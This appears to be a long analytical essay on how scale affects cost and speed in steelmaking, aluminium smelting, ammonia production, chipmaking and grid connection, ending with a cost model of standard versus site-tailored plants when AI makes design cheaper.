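In a blast furnace, iron ore and coke (coal baked until it is mostly carbon) sink down a tall shaft while hot air blows in near the bottom. The burning coke produces carbon monoxide, which takes the oxygen out of the ore, and molten iron collects at the base.

A furnace with a tenth of the length, width and height of a larger one has a thousandth of the volume but a hundredth of the wall area. If both make the same amount of iron per cubic metre each day and lose the same amount of heat per square metre of wall, the small furnace loses ten times as much heat per tonne. This assumes that both linings are equally thick. If the small furnace's lining were a tenth as thick, each square metre would lose ten times as much heat, and the loss per tonne would be a hundred times that of the large furnace.

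The effect of shrinking a furnace on its fuel use depends on how much heat the large furnace loses. A furnace of about 1,500 cubic metres loses only 1 to 4 percent of its heat, depending on how worn its lining is and how much powdered coal it burns. A furnace a tenth the size in each dimension, with a volume of 1.5 cubic metres, would lose roughly 10 to 40 percent.

Results from a small experimental furnace can be used to check the scaling argument. *Final Evaluation of the ULCOS TGR-BF Pilot Tests* (Pettersson, Sikström and Eklund, 2012) describes a 9-cubic-metre furnace that the Swedish mining company LKAB uses for trials. It makes 36 tonnes of iron a day and uses about 530 kilograms of fuel per tonne, about 6 percent more than the roughly 500 kilograms used in modern commercial furnaces. This is at the favourable end of the scaling argument's prediction, which is a heat loss of 6 to 20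 percent at this size. The small furnace probably benefits from working faster, since it makes about twice as much iron per cubic metre each day as the largest furnaces.

Natsui, Sunahara and colleagues (2020), in *Progression of Experimental Blast Furnace in Hasaki R&D Center*, consider relatively large heat losses unavoidable in a furnace as small as their 4-cubic-metre one. But they estimate that the material inside it pressed down with only about 7 percent of the force in a commercial furnace. A small furnace could therefore use weaker coke that a tall column of ore would crush.

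Larger plants save far more on capital and labour than on fuel. In a decades-old comparison by UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, a steelworks making 100,000 tonnes a year cost $692 per tonne of yearly capacity, and one making 2.5 million tonnes cost $252. That implies a scaling exponent of 0.69. Production costs fell from $177 to $89 a tonne. Automation could remove much of the larger plant's advantage in labour, as Dahlgren and colleagues argue for power stations, but the gap in construction cost would remain.

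Large furnaces are also easy to keep stable. According to *Technical description of blast furnace operation*, a zone of nearly constant temperature high in the shaft shields the hotter region below from disturbances, even in a very large furnace. However, the same account says that interruptions quickly cancel the savings from size, so a furnace should be no larger than its supplies and market can reliably support. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, puts the economic optimum at 4,500 to 5,000 cubic metres, producing 3 to 3.5 million tonnes of iron a year, a size that also suits the rest of the steelworks.

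Small blast furnaces have become much more productive. *Modern mini and compact blast furnaces* describes a 600-cubic-metre design that can make over 0.7 million tonnes a year, whereas furnaces of that size used to make at most 0.3 million. Small furnaces are easier to run and quicker to reline, according to IspatGuru's *Important aspects of design of blast furnace and associated ancillary equipments*, but their iron costs more. Even the compact design is a large construction project compared with solar panels and batteries.

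### Steel from scrap and hydrogen

Mini-mills have done more than any small blast furnace to shrink steelmaking. They melt scrap in an electric furnace, so they need no coke ovens or blast furnace. Tarr's *The Minimum Optimal Scale Steel Plant in the Mid-1970's* reports that most studies in the mid-1960s put the smallest efficient plant for flat steel at 4 million tons a year. Some mini-mills now run profitably at a few hundred thousand tonnes a year, and electric furnaces make about 70 percent of American steel.

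Mini-mills depend on scrap or on iron that someone else has made. Copper and other impurities in scrap make some grades of steel harder to produce. In a fast-growing economy, the supply of scrap would be a bigger problem, because most scrap comes from products made decades earlier. If steel use doubled every year or two, nearly all the iron would have to come from ore.

Hydrogen can replace carbon monoxide in removing oxygen from iron ore. Each tonne of iron takes about 55 kilograms of hydrogen, which needs nearly 3 megawatt-hours of electricity to make. By 2024, Sweden's HYBRIT project had produced more than 5,000 tonnes of iron this way in a pilot plant. But Stegra, another Swedish company, designed its commercial plant for about 2 million tonnes a year, and in late 2025 it was looking for roughly another €1 billion to finish it. The electrolysers that make the hydrogen are modular, but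 the shaft furnace benefits from size much as a blast furnace does. The main obstacle is the price of electricity and equipment, which engineering can reduce.

### Aluminium cells that share one circuit

An aluminium smelter consists of hundreds of nearly identical cells, or pots. Each passes a current through alumina dissolved in molten salt at about 960°C, and liquid aluminium collects at the bottom. The Al Taweelah smelter in Abu Dhabi has 1,262 cells and cast 1.6 million tonnes of metal in 2025, about 3.5 tonnes per cell per day. The cells are modular in the ordinary sense, since workers can bypass one, replace its lining and return it to service.

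Aluminum smelters stay large because of the way their cells use electricity. A modern cell takes around 400,000 amperes at little more than 4 volts. Giving every cell its own power supply would require hundreds of converters, each able to handle that current. Smelters instead connect about 300 cells in series, so the same current flows through all of them and their voltages add up to about 1,300 volts. One line draws roughly 500 megawatts through a shared set of transformers and converters.

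A failure in that shared equipment stops the whole line. The current also keeps the salt molten, so the cells start to freeze within a few hours of a power cut. After a blackout in April 2017, Aluminium Bahrain had to stop 274 of the 336 working cells in one line. AlCircle's *Potline turnaround* estimates that an uncontrolled freeze takes six to twelve months to reverse and costs about $100 million in replacements. Even a managed shutdown shortens the life of a cell lining, normally 1,700 to 3,000 days, by 100 to 400 days.

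The Al Taweelah smelter went into emergency shutdown on 28 March 2026, after an Iranian attack on the surrounding industrial zone. Its owner soon warned that full recovery could take up to 12 months, according to TRT World's *Emirates Global Aluminium projects year‑long recovery to full production after attack* (2026). Workers had to repair the damage before powering up the first line in late May. By 27 August they had restarted 315 cells, and the owner expected full production in the first quarter of 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *EGA restores 25% of Al Taweelah smelter* (2026). Meeting that schedule would require restarting at least four cells a day.

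The recovery shows both the advantage of modular cells and the weakness of their shared circuit. Each cell reaches full production about a week after it restarts, and some of its metal helps to start others, so output returns in stages. Century Aluminum lost two-thirds of the capacity of a smelter in Iceland when the transformers on one line failed. The company repaired them and began restarting the line in April, months before replacements were due to arrive (Century Aluminum, 2026).

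Shorter lines with separate power supplies would limit such losses, but each cell would cost more. Backup batteries could also help. Running a 500-megawatt line for four hours takes 2 gigawatt-hours of storage, or about $180 million of battery packs at 2026 prices, though just keeping the cells warm would take less. The size of the line is mostly a choice about cost, even though the risk of freezing comes from physics.

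Some start-ups want to make iron in cells too. The American company Boston Metal passes current through molten oxide at about 1,600°C, and in 2025 it made more than a tonne of metal in its largest cell. That process has the same heat problem as aluminium smelting. Its competitor Electra works at about 60°C, so small cells lose little heat, and it planned to open a 500-tonne-a-year demonstration plant in 2026. Low-temperature cells are the closest thing to a granular way of making iron from ore, but they need a lot of electricity and electrode area, and nobody yet knows what they will cost at scale.

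### Why ammonia plants grew

Ammonia is the basis of most nitrogen fertiliser. Nearly all of it comes from the Haber–Bosch process, which combines hydrogen and nitrogen over a catalyst at 400 to 500°C and typically 100 to 250 times atmospheric pressure. Only about a fifth of the gas reacts on each pass, so the plant has to cool the mixture, remove the ammonia and recycle the rest.

Pressure vessels are a weaker reason to build large plants than they seem, because a large vessel needs as much steel per cubic metre of gas as a small one. At 200 atmospheres, with steel that can safely bear 150 megapascals, a long cylinder of any width needs roughly 0.27 cubic metres of steel per cubic metre of gas. Small vessels still cost more per tonne of ammonia because each needs its own valves, seals and inspections.

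Compressors are a better reason to build large ammonia plants. Large plants use centrifugal compressors, in which spinning wheels throw the gas outward. These are cheap and reliable for large flows, but the gas takes up less volume as its pressure rises. At 200 atmospheres, the gas needed to make one tonne of ammonia a day flows at only about 10 litres a minute, similar to water from a kitchen tap. At that flow, the last wheel would need channels so narrow that friction and leakage would waste much of the energy. When the industry adopted centrifugal compressors in the 1960s, they were practical only in plants making more than about 600 tonnes a day. Smaller plants use piston compressors, which work at low flows but cost more per tonne of ammonia and need more maintenance.

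Heat recovery also favours size in plants that make hydrogen from natural gas. Their furnaces give off a lot of heat, and large plants turn it into steam to drive the compressors. A small plant would need similar boilers and turbines for very little steam. This advantage shrinks when the hydrogen comes from water and electricity, because the plant has no hot furnace. The ammonia reaction releases only about 0.75 megawatt-hours of heat per tonne of ammonia, equal to 6 or 7 percent of the electricity an electrolysis-based plant uses.

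### Ammonia in a container

The largest ammonia plants are still getting larger. In 2022 the Qatari company QAFCO ordered a plant that would make a record 3,500 tonnes a day on a single production line by early 2026, according to Digital Refining's *thyssenkrupp Uhde to build world-scale Blue Ammonia plant for QAFCO* (2022). The Danish company Topsoe offers a design for 6,000 tonnes a day, according to PTQ's *NARTC 2025 Conference Newspaper* (2025). A plant in Beaumont, Texas, with a capacity of 1.1 million tonnes a year, made its first ammonia in December 2025, as Indian Chemical News' *Beaumont New Ammonia facility produces first output* (2025) reports. The energy company Woodside had agreed to pay about $2.35 billion for it, including the cost of finishing construction.

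At the other extreme, the start-up TalusAg builds ammonia plants in shipping containers. Its pilot plant in Boone, Iowa, cost about $5 million and can make 1 to 2 tons a day, according to Canary Media's *Can locally made green ammonia replace fertilizer from fossil fuels?*. The Ammonia Energy Association's *Landus and TalusAg* says the company's system can make up to 20 tons a day. That figure probably describes a larger version, since a $5 million pilot making 20 tons a day would have cost much less per ton of daily capacity than the Texas plant.

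The table compares the construction costs of Beaumont and Boone. Its energy figures are typical of a large gas-fed plant and of a small electric design by STFC, a British public research body.

| | Large plant, natural gas | Containerised plant, electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Output per day | about 3,000 tonnes | 1–2 tonnes |
| Construction cost per tonne of yearly capacity | about $2,100 | $7,000–14,000 |
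| Energy per tonne of ammonia | 8–9 MWh of gas | about 12 MWh of electricity |

The small Iowa plant costs three to six times as much per tonne of capacity as the plant in Beaumont, Texas, but the six-tenths rule predicts an even larger gap. Scaling down from Beaumont, the rule predicts that a plant making 1.5 tonnes a day would cost about $25 million. The Iowa plant cost a fifth of that, even though it makes its own hydrogen and the Beaumont plant buys hydrogen from a neighbour.

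Energy is a larger handicap for the small ammonia plant, mostly because it uses electricity instead of gas. It needs 12 megawatt-hours per tonne, and a large electric plant would need about 10, so small size accounts for only about 2. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the small plant's electricity costs $600 a tonne, while a large American plant might spend around $100 on gas. Local production can recover part of the difference because, according to Canary Media, transport adds hundreds of dollars a ton to the price some farmers pay.

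The advertised output of solar-powered plants can also be misleading. *Talus Renewables* (Atchison, 2023) describes a 1-tonne-a-day plant in Kenya and a 10-tonne design that needs 11.5 megawatts of solar power. At a capacity factor of 25 percent, those panels would supply enough electricity for only about 6 tonnes a day, so 10 tonnes is presumably a maximum.

Several of the remaining problems look like engineering problems. PtX Hub, a German-funded programme on hydrogen-based products, lists heat loss, compression energy and limited flexibility as difficulties for small plants. One remedy is to absorb the ammonia in a solid instead of condensing it, which allows lower temperatures and pressures. Flexibility has also improved. According to Topsoe's *World's first dynamic green ammonia plant starts operations in Denmark* (2025), a Danish plant that began operating in 2025 and makes 5,000 tonnes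 a year adjusts its production to the changing output of its solar panels and wind turbines without storing hydrogen.

Builders can also split only part of a plant into small units, where that works well. A $4.2 billion complex in Songyuan, China, uses 64 electrolysers to supply shared equipment that makes 200,000 tonnes of ammonia and methanol a year, according to New Energy World. This design keeps the efficient large compressors, but the first electrolysers can't be used to make ammonia until the shared equipment is ready.

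### The tool that a chip factory has to keep busy

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through or off a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The finest circuits need extreme-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that use it in production. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs about 30 percent of the light that reaches it, so about 2 percent is left after ten mirrors and a reflecting mask.

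The machine therefore needs a very bright source, almost perfectly smooth mirrors, and a stage that positions the wafer to within a few nanometres. A buyer wanting a tenth of the output could use a dimmer source but would still need the mirrors, the vacuum and the stage. This makes the tool hard to split into smaller units, even though no physical law requires it to process so many wafers.

Suppose a tool costs $200 million and lasts five years. At a million exposures (single passes of one wafer) a year, or 114 an hour without a break, the tool costs $40 per exposure. At a tenth of that rate, it costs $400 per exposure. An advanced wafer may need about 20 such exposures, so the lower rate raises the tool cost per wafer from $800 to $8,000.

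One busy tool can process about 4,000 wafers a month, but a factory with only one would leave much of its other equipment's capacity unused. Between exposures, other machines deposit films, etch them, implant atoms, and clean and measure the wafer, in a sequence of a thousand or more steps. Every wafer needs all of these steps, so the factory must have every kind of machine, and the kinds work at different speeds. The table uses invented capacities for three kinds of machine.

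| Machine | Wafers a month one machine can handle | Factory making 1,500 a month | Factory making 30,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 4,000 | 1 machine, 38% busy | 8 machines, 94% busy |
| Ion implanter | 10,000 | 1 machine, 15% busy | 3 machines, 100% busy |
| Etcher | 1,500 | 1 machine, 100% busy | 20 machines, 100% busy |

Even test production of chips requires many tools. Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese company, had connected more than 200 by June 2025 just to begin it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. The company now has to find customers for 25,000 wafers a month. A half-empty factory loses value as fast as a full one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

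### Attempts to shrink chipmaking

Japan's Minimal Fab is the most thorough attempt to make a small chip factory. AIST, the national research institute that led it, replaced the usual 300-millimetre wafer with a half-inch one and put each process in a small machine of standard design. The system needs no clean room. AIST claims it cuts the cost of very small production runs to between a hundredth and a thousandth of the usual cost.

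A set of machines for making chips on half-inch wafers starts at $5.8 million, while a TSMC factory that makes more than 100,000 large wafers a month costs up to $10 billion, according to SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020). The $10 billion would buy about 1,700 sets. But a half-inch wafer has less than a five-hundredth of the area of a large one, so each set would have to finish a wafer every 80 seconds for them to match the factory's output. A basic set is far too slow for that because each wafer has to return to the same few machines many times.

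The bigger sacrifice is in the circuits, because Minimal Fab prints features about half a micrometre wide at best, similar to ordinary chips of around 1990. That is good enough for sensors and simple controllers, and the system has found some use, though not as a replacement for large factories. Japan's space agency made prototype circuits for spacecraft with it, as described in JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019). Yokogawa markets it for trial designs in *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production*. By 2024 the Japanese government was reviving it to train chip workers, according to Shen's *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent*.

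Electron beams can draw much finer lines and need no mask, but they are slow because electrons repel one another, which blurs a strong beam. If a wafer needs 30 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre over half its area, and the tool can deliver one microampere without blurring, one layer takes about three hours, compared with about 20 seconds on an extreme-ultraviolet machine. Splitting the current among many beams helps but is difficult. The Dutch company Mapper spent years on a machine with thousands of beams before it went bankrupt in 2018. The American company Multibeam has since sold machines for less demanding features, where speed matters less than avoiding the cost of masks.

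Other start-ups want a cheaper source of very short-wavelength light. The American company Substrate produces X-rays with a particle accelerator and claims to have printed 12-nanometre features. It aims to cut the cost of an advanced wafer from an estimated $100,000 to under $10,000 by the end of the decade, according to Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC*. Advanced wafers reportedly sell for closer to $30,000 today, so the saving relative to current prices would be smaller.

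TechInsights' *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* compares the method to one IBM demonstrated in the early 1990s. Bloomberg Government's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) says Substrate "faces long odds". Printing a sharp test pattern is also much easier than making millions of chips with every layer correctly aligned. The Norwegian company Lace, which uses a beam of helium atoms, has raised $40 million (3DTested, *Norwegian start-up raises $40 million for helium atom beam lithography*, 2026), but it too has yet to show its method in commercial production.

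Cheaper lithography would lower the smallest economical output of a chip factory, because an idle tool would waste less money. The factory would still need all its other machines, and Substrate plans to build complete factories, according to heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*. Particle accelerators could instead raise the smallest economical output. xLight, an American start-up with $150 million of government funding, is developing one as a light source for extreme-ultraviolet machines. If a single accelerator supplied many machines, they would share a costly light source, much as aluminium cells share a power supply, and a fault in the accelerator could stop all the machines.

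## Permits and grid connection for small units

Every generator needs a site and usually permission to connect to the grid, so spare capacity in panel factories doesn't guarantee more solar power. In the United States, a large plant typically takes more than five years to go from grid application to operation, while a rooftop system often takes two or three months. But solar farms of only a few megawatts can wait nearly as long as large plants. Using small panels saves little time unless the whole project is small and can use existing wires.

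### How a large generator gets approval

A developer starts by buying or leasing land, then asks a county, city or state siting board for permission to build. If the project is on federal land or needs certain federal permits, an agency must first review its environmental effects. Plants that burn fuel need an air permit, and many projects need other permits to protect water or wildlife.

Grid connection can proceed at the same time. The developer files an interconnection request, pays a deposit and shows that it controls the land. The grid operator usually studies a group of requests together. Its engineers simulate the grid with the new plants running and look for overloaded lines, unstable voltage and circuit breakers too weak to interrupt a short circuit. In a second study, they work out which upgrades the grid needs, what the upgrades will cost and how long they will take. The developer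 then signs an interconnection agreement, and crews build the upgrades.

When projects withdraw, the grid operator may have to repeat its connection study. Suppose five solar farms share a $100 million line upgrade at $20 million each. If two withdraw and the other three still need the upgrade, each owes about $33 million, and another may withdraw because of the higher cost.

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 mostly eastern states, began studying one group of 306 projects for grid connection. Only 216 reached the second phase and 130 the third, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The main studies averaged 120, 183 and 152 days in the three phases, or about 15 months in total. *Queued Up* (Seel, 2025) points out that regulators designed the process in 2003 for a system with fewer, larger plants.

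Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the main national figures. Its July 2026 data show 2,061 GW of generation and storage waiting to connect, down from almost 2,600 GW at the end of 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. In 2025, the median time from request to signed agreement was well over three years, and from request to operation more than five years. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts the median time in the queue at 60 months, up from 20 months in 2005.

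Of the capacity in grid connection requests filed between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had been withdrawn. Even after the developer has signed a connection agreement, more than 40 percent of capacity is withdrawn. Developers often apply at several sites to find out where connection is cheapest, so many withdrawals don't represent a lost power station, but the extra applications still take up engineers' time and delay other projects.

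### Where small systems escape

A utility can usually assume that one more rooftop system won't overload anything, so it skips most interconnection studies. *Interconnection Timelines and Costs for Distributed Energy Projects in the United States* (Chelminski, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents the first national data on small projects. The table covers applications from 2020, except those that developers withdrew.

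| Project size | Operating within a year | Still in process about five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 kW | 97% | 2% |
| 30–100 kW | 54% | 15% |
| 500 kW–1 MW | 6% | 77% |
| 1–5 MW | 1% | 60% |

Small solar projects have a shorter wait, but most of this advantage is gone once a project reaches 1 MW, which is only 2,500 panels. Among solar projects that started operating, the median wait was 2 months for those under 30 kW and 45 months for those of 1 to 5 MW. Most of these data come from a few states, mainly New York, Arizona and Massachusetts, and some projects still listed as in process may have been abandoned.

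Type approval also saves time. A laboratory tests a model of inverter, checking among other things that it shuts down when the grid fails, and utilities then accept every unit of that model. Developers of small modular reactors would like regulators to treat reactors similarly.

Germany has gone furthest with plug-in solar, usually one or two balcony panels and a small inverter plugged into an ordinary socket. Since 2024 a household has only had to register its system online if the inverter delivers no more than 800 watts and the panels no more than 2,000. The inverter limit matches the 800-watt threshold at which a European grid code's technical requirements begin. Registrations passed one million in mid-2025. At a capacity factor of 10 percent, a million of these systems average about 80 MW, less than a tenth of the average output of a 1,200 MW reactor.

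In 2025 Utah became the first American state to pass a similar law. It lets residents plug in up to 1,200 watts without the utility's approval. Legislators in many other states have proposed their own versions.

These limits also protect household wiring from overload. A German system adds at most 3.5 amperes to a household circuit, which typically has a 16-ampere breaker. A 1,200-watt system on an American 120-volt circuit adds 10 amperes. The breaker measures only the current coming from the grid, so wiring rated for 15 amperes could carry 25 without tripping it. American systems of that size therefore need a dedicated circuit or other protection.

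### Pakistan's solar boom

Small solar systems spread quickly in Pakistan without a national plan. Electricity prices more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, just as Chinese panels became very cheap. Pakistan imported about 17 GW of panels in 2024, roughly twice as much as the year before, while all the power stations on its national grid have a combined capacity of about 46 GW. These figures are approximate because nobody counts every installation.

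At a capacity factor of 18 percent, one year's imports would generate about 27 terawatt-hours a year, or around a fifth of the grid's annual output. Planners could not see much of this growth. At the end of 2024, only about 4 GW of solar was registered for net metering, which credits customers for the power they export. Many other owners exported no power, so they had no reason to register.

Pakistan's solar boom has made its grid's financial problems worse. The country's contracts with power stations require it to pay them for being available, even when they don't run, and these fixed payments make up about two-thirds of the cost of buying power. If sales fall by 10 percent, the average cost of each remaining unit rises by about 7 percent. Higher prices then encourage more people to buy panels, which leaves poorer customers without panels paying a larger share of the fixed costs. Solar owners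 still use grid power in the evening, so the grid needs nearly as much capacity as before but sells less power at midday.

The government has tried to slow the boom. It introduced a 10 percent sales tax on imported panels in 2025, and in early 2026 the regulator replaced net metering with a scheme that pays much less for exported power. After a public outcry, the government sought to protect existing customers. These changes make new systems less profitable, but owners can still use the power at home, especially now that batteries are cheap.

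### Limits on small projects

Utilities can connect small systems without detailed studies only while there are few of them on each local line. Suppose a 50-kilowatt transformer serves ten houses, and each house wants to install 8 kilowatts of solar. At noon, when the houses are using little power, six systems would send 48 kilowatts back through the transformer, and a seventh would overload it. The utility could install a larger transformer, but at the height of the recent American shortage these took up to two years to arrive. It could also limit each house's exports to 5 kilowatts, which would let all ten connect.

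The number of approvals grows with the number of sites. A gigawatt of 8-kilowatt rooftop systems requires 125,000 applications. If each took utility staff two hours, the total would be 250,000 hours, or about a year's work for 140 people. Software could do much of this work almost instantly. A federal programme aims for small systems to get a grid-connection agreement within one day by 2030, according to Berkeley Lab (2026). In 2025 the median wait was 97 days in Chelminski and colleagues' sample, which came almost entirely from New Jersey.

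Large solar farms avoid this multiplication but need land. Matching the yearly output of a 1,200 MW reactor takes about 4,300 MW of panels. At two hectares per megawatt, they would cover roughly 86 square kilometres. That would mean 43 farms of 100 MW each, and residents can object to every one. Since 2021, Ohio has let counties ban large wind and solar farms across much of their territory.

National governments can also hold projects up. American developers reported that 59 GW of clean-energy projects were delayed by an average of 19 months (Chediak, 2026, *Nearly 60 gigawatts of U.S. clean power stalled, trade group finds*). The causes included slow grid connections, supply shortages and regulation, and the Trump administration had delayed approvals on federal land. The count comes from an industry group that wants faster approvals. Developers still completed more than 50 GW of wind, solar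 and batteries in 2025.

The order in which operators study projects can favour large plants too. pv magazine USA's *Interconnection queues cut across new renewable and fossil source timelines* (2026) describes utilities giving priority to plants that can supply power on demand rather than to those that applied first. Solar farms with batteries can compete for this priority, but their developers have to persuade the utility that the farms are as reliable as a gas plant.

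### Power on the customer's own site

A customer can avoid the generator queue by producing power behind its own meter. Data-centre developers increasingly do this because a grid connection can take more than five years, according to pv magazine USA's *U.S. data center pipeline growth slows as grid constraints mount* (2026). A site with no grid connection doesn't affect the grid, but one that keeps a connection for backup can still cause problems by suddenly drawing more power. For example, a factory that uses 100 MW and generates 80 MW itself normally draws 20 MW from the grid, but it needs the full 100 MW as soon as its generators fail.

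The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has begun to change the rules for these sites. In June 2026 it upheld a 50 MW threshold in PJM's rules for netting, which means subtracting a customer's own generation from its demand. The National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) explains that PJM must also offer new services to customers willing to limit what they draw from the grid. On the same day, FERC told grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large loads, which it defined as new customers needing at least 50 MW at one site (The National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026)).

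The new rules are still unsettled. In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on state powers (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A month later PJM proposed studying large customers and generators together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

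Texas showed how quickly a government can close an exemption for self-powered sites. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott halted data-centre approvals until ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had audited the projects. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 projects needing 474 GW, over five times the grid's record demand, and that data centres made about 90 percent of the requests. But ERCOT said it could stop only grid connections of 75 MW or more. *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (KERA News, 2026) reports that smaller data centres and those building their own power plants could carry on.

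The exemption lasted seven weeks, until Governor Abbott ordered the state's environmental agency on 21 September to stop issuing permits for data centres. The order affected even sites with no grid connection if they needed an air permit or another authorisation from the agency (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance*, 2026).

Abbott's moratorium on Texas data center permits was hard to enforce. Two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after he announced it, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). The agency said it had suspended those permits, and it shut down its automated filing system so that staff would review paper applications, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (La Nación).

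Abbott lost the November election, and the agency resumed issuing permits that month. ERCOT was still finishing its audit in early December, and the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a new moratorium, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

### The gas turbines in Memphis

A dispute in Memphis concerns whether temporary generators need permits. Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre there in 2024, before the local utility could supply all the power the company wanted, and brought in gas turbines on trailers. By spring 2025 environmental lawyers had counted 35 turbines, totalling about 420 MW, none of which had an air permit. The county health department considered them temporary equipment, exempt for up to 364 days. Opponents argued that the turbines were in effect a power station and that federal law allowed no such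 exemption.

The number of turbines matters because American air-quality rules generally add up emissions from equipment under common control on one site. The lawyers estimated that all 35 could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or roughly 34 to 57 tons each. One turbine would be well below the 250-ton threshold for the strictest federal review that typically applies, but five to eight together would exceed it. Dividing a power station into small units on one site therefore doesn't avoid the review.

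In July 2025 the county issued xAI a permit for 15 turbines. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the argument that portable turbines were exempt from permits, but set looser emission limits for some temporary ones. By then xAI had installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators accepted a similar exemption. The exemptions let xAI start using power long before an ordinary permit process would have ended, while residents near the turbines lived with the pollution as officials argued over the rules.

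### How much of the advantage is physical

A crew can install a rooftop system in a day or two because the building, wires and customer are already there. A large plant may need a new substation or power line, which would take time to build even if the law changed.

Most of the remaining wait for small systems is administrative. According to Chelminski and colleagues, the median time to an agreement for systems under 50 kilowatts was 5 days in Rhode Island, 26 in Minnesota, 115 in New Jersey and 193 in Washington, DC. The figures cover different years and utilities, but the equipment is much the same, so physical differences can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

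Procedure probably also accounts for more than half of the wait for large plants, since well over three of the five-plus years pass before the developer signs an agreement. This estimate is rough because the two medians cover different projects and developers also use the time to arrange finance and permits. Texas connects generators faster than other American grids, probably because of a policy called connect and manage, according to pv magazine USA (2026). New plants there can connect before the operator has reinforced distant lines, but must reduce their output when those lines are full. In November 2026 FERC also approved faster studies for about 125 GW of projects in the queue of MISO, which covers much of the Midwest (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). Large plants could therefore gain much of the speed that small systems have now.

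Governments can also slow small units down, more easily when the units are concentrated in one place. A few orders can stop a cluster of turbines or a large solar farm, but removing millions of panels from roofs would take a huge effort. An AI-directed industry that ran on panels and batteries on its own land would need neither a grid connection nor an air permit for its power supply. It would still need permission to use the land, and in Texas the agency that Abbott told to stop issuing permits also regulates stormwater from construction sites.

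## How cheap AI design work changes the choice between standard units and one-off plants

The maker of a standard product spreads its design cost over every copy, while the owner of a one-off plant pays for a whole design alone. If AI makes design much cheaper, one-off plants gain more, so an AI-directed industry might build more of them. But for a company with many sites, this gain is probably too small to justify choosing them over standard units, because building the same design repeatedly saves more than cheap design does. One-off plants become the better choice if builders can carry what they learn from one design to the next.

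### Design cost and the number of copies

Suppose a company needs *N* plants, a design costs *D*, and the first standard unit costs *B* to build. If *A* is the average effect of learning over all *N* units, each site costs

*D*/*N* + *A·B*

If the company instead tailors every plant to its site, and tailoring saves a share *s* of the build cost, each site costs

*D* + (1 − *s*)*B*

Tailoring a plant to its site can save money because a standard unit has to suit the softest ground, the hottest summer and the worst earthquake risk among all its sites. Owners at most sites therefore pay for strength or cooling they don't need.

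Suppose ten sites each need a plant that would cost $1 billion to build, a design costs $200 million, and tailoring the design to a site cuts the build cost by 10 percent. With a 10 percent learning rate, the tenth standard unit costs $705 million to build, and the ten units average $799 million. Splitting the cost of one design across the ten sites adds $20 million per unit, for a total of about $820 million each. A tailored plant costs $900 million to build and $200 million to design, or $1,100 million in total.

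If AI cuts the cost of a design from $200 million to $20 million, the standard unit costs about $800 million a site and the tailored plant $920 million. The gap narrows from $280 million to $120 million. Even if design were free, the tailored plant would cost $900 million and the standard unit $799 million. With a $20 million design, tailoring would have to save about 22 percent of the build cost to be the cheaper choice, compared with 38 percent with a $200 million design.

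Cheap design matters more when there are few sites. If each design costs $200 million, the standard unit is cheaper with as few as two sites. If each costs $20 million, tailored plants are cheaper for two sites, the options cost about the same for three, and the standard unit is cheaper for four or more.

### When tailored plants win

The example assumes that builders learn nothing from one tailored plant that helps them with the next. This is too pessimistic, since the same crews and suppliers may work on all ten. If *A*ₜ is the average effect of learning across tailored plants, they are cheaper when

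*D* + (1 − *s*)*A*ₜ*B* < *D*/*N* + *A·B*

If each design costs $20 million, this happens when tailored plants have a learning rate above about 6.4 percent. The table gives the cost per site in millions of dollars, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Learning rates | Standard, $200 million design | Tailored, $200 million design | Standard, $20 million design | Tailored, $20 million design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
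| Standard 10%, tailored 0% | 820 | 1,100 | 800 | 920 |
| Standard 10%, tailored 7% | 820 | 970 | 800 | 790 |
| Both 10% | 820 | 920 | 800 | 740 |
| Both 0% | 1,020 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 920 |

The 7 percent in the second row comes from the history of American reactors. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites Komanoff's finding that cost and construction time both fell by 7 percent each time an engineering firm doubled the number of plants it had built. At that rate, tailored plants with cheap designs cost slightly less than standard ones. But a firm's plants presumably shared parts of their designs, so the learning rate for truly different plants may be lower.

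The standard unit's 10 percent learning rate isn't guaranteed either. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that later American nuclear plants of a given kind cost more than the first. If repetition saves nothing, cheap design makes tailored plants the better choice. The standard unit needs a learning rate of at least about 4 percent to remain the better choice.

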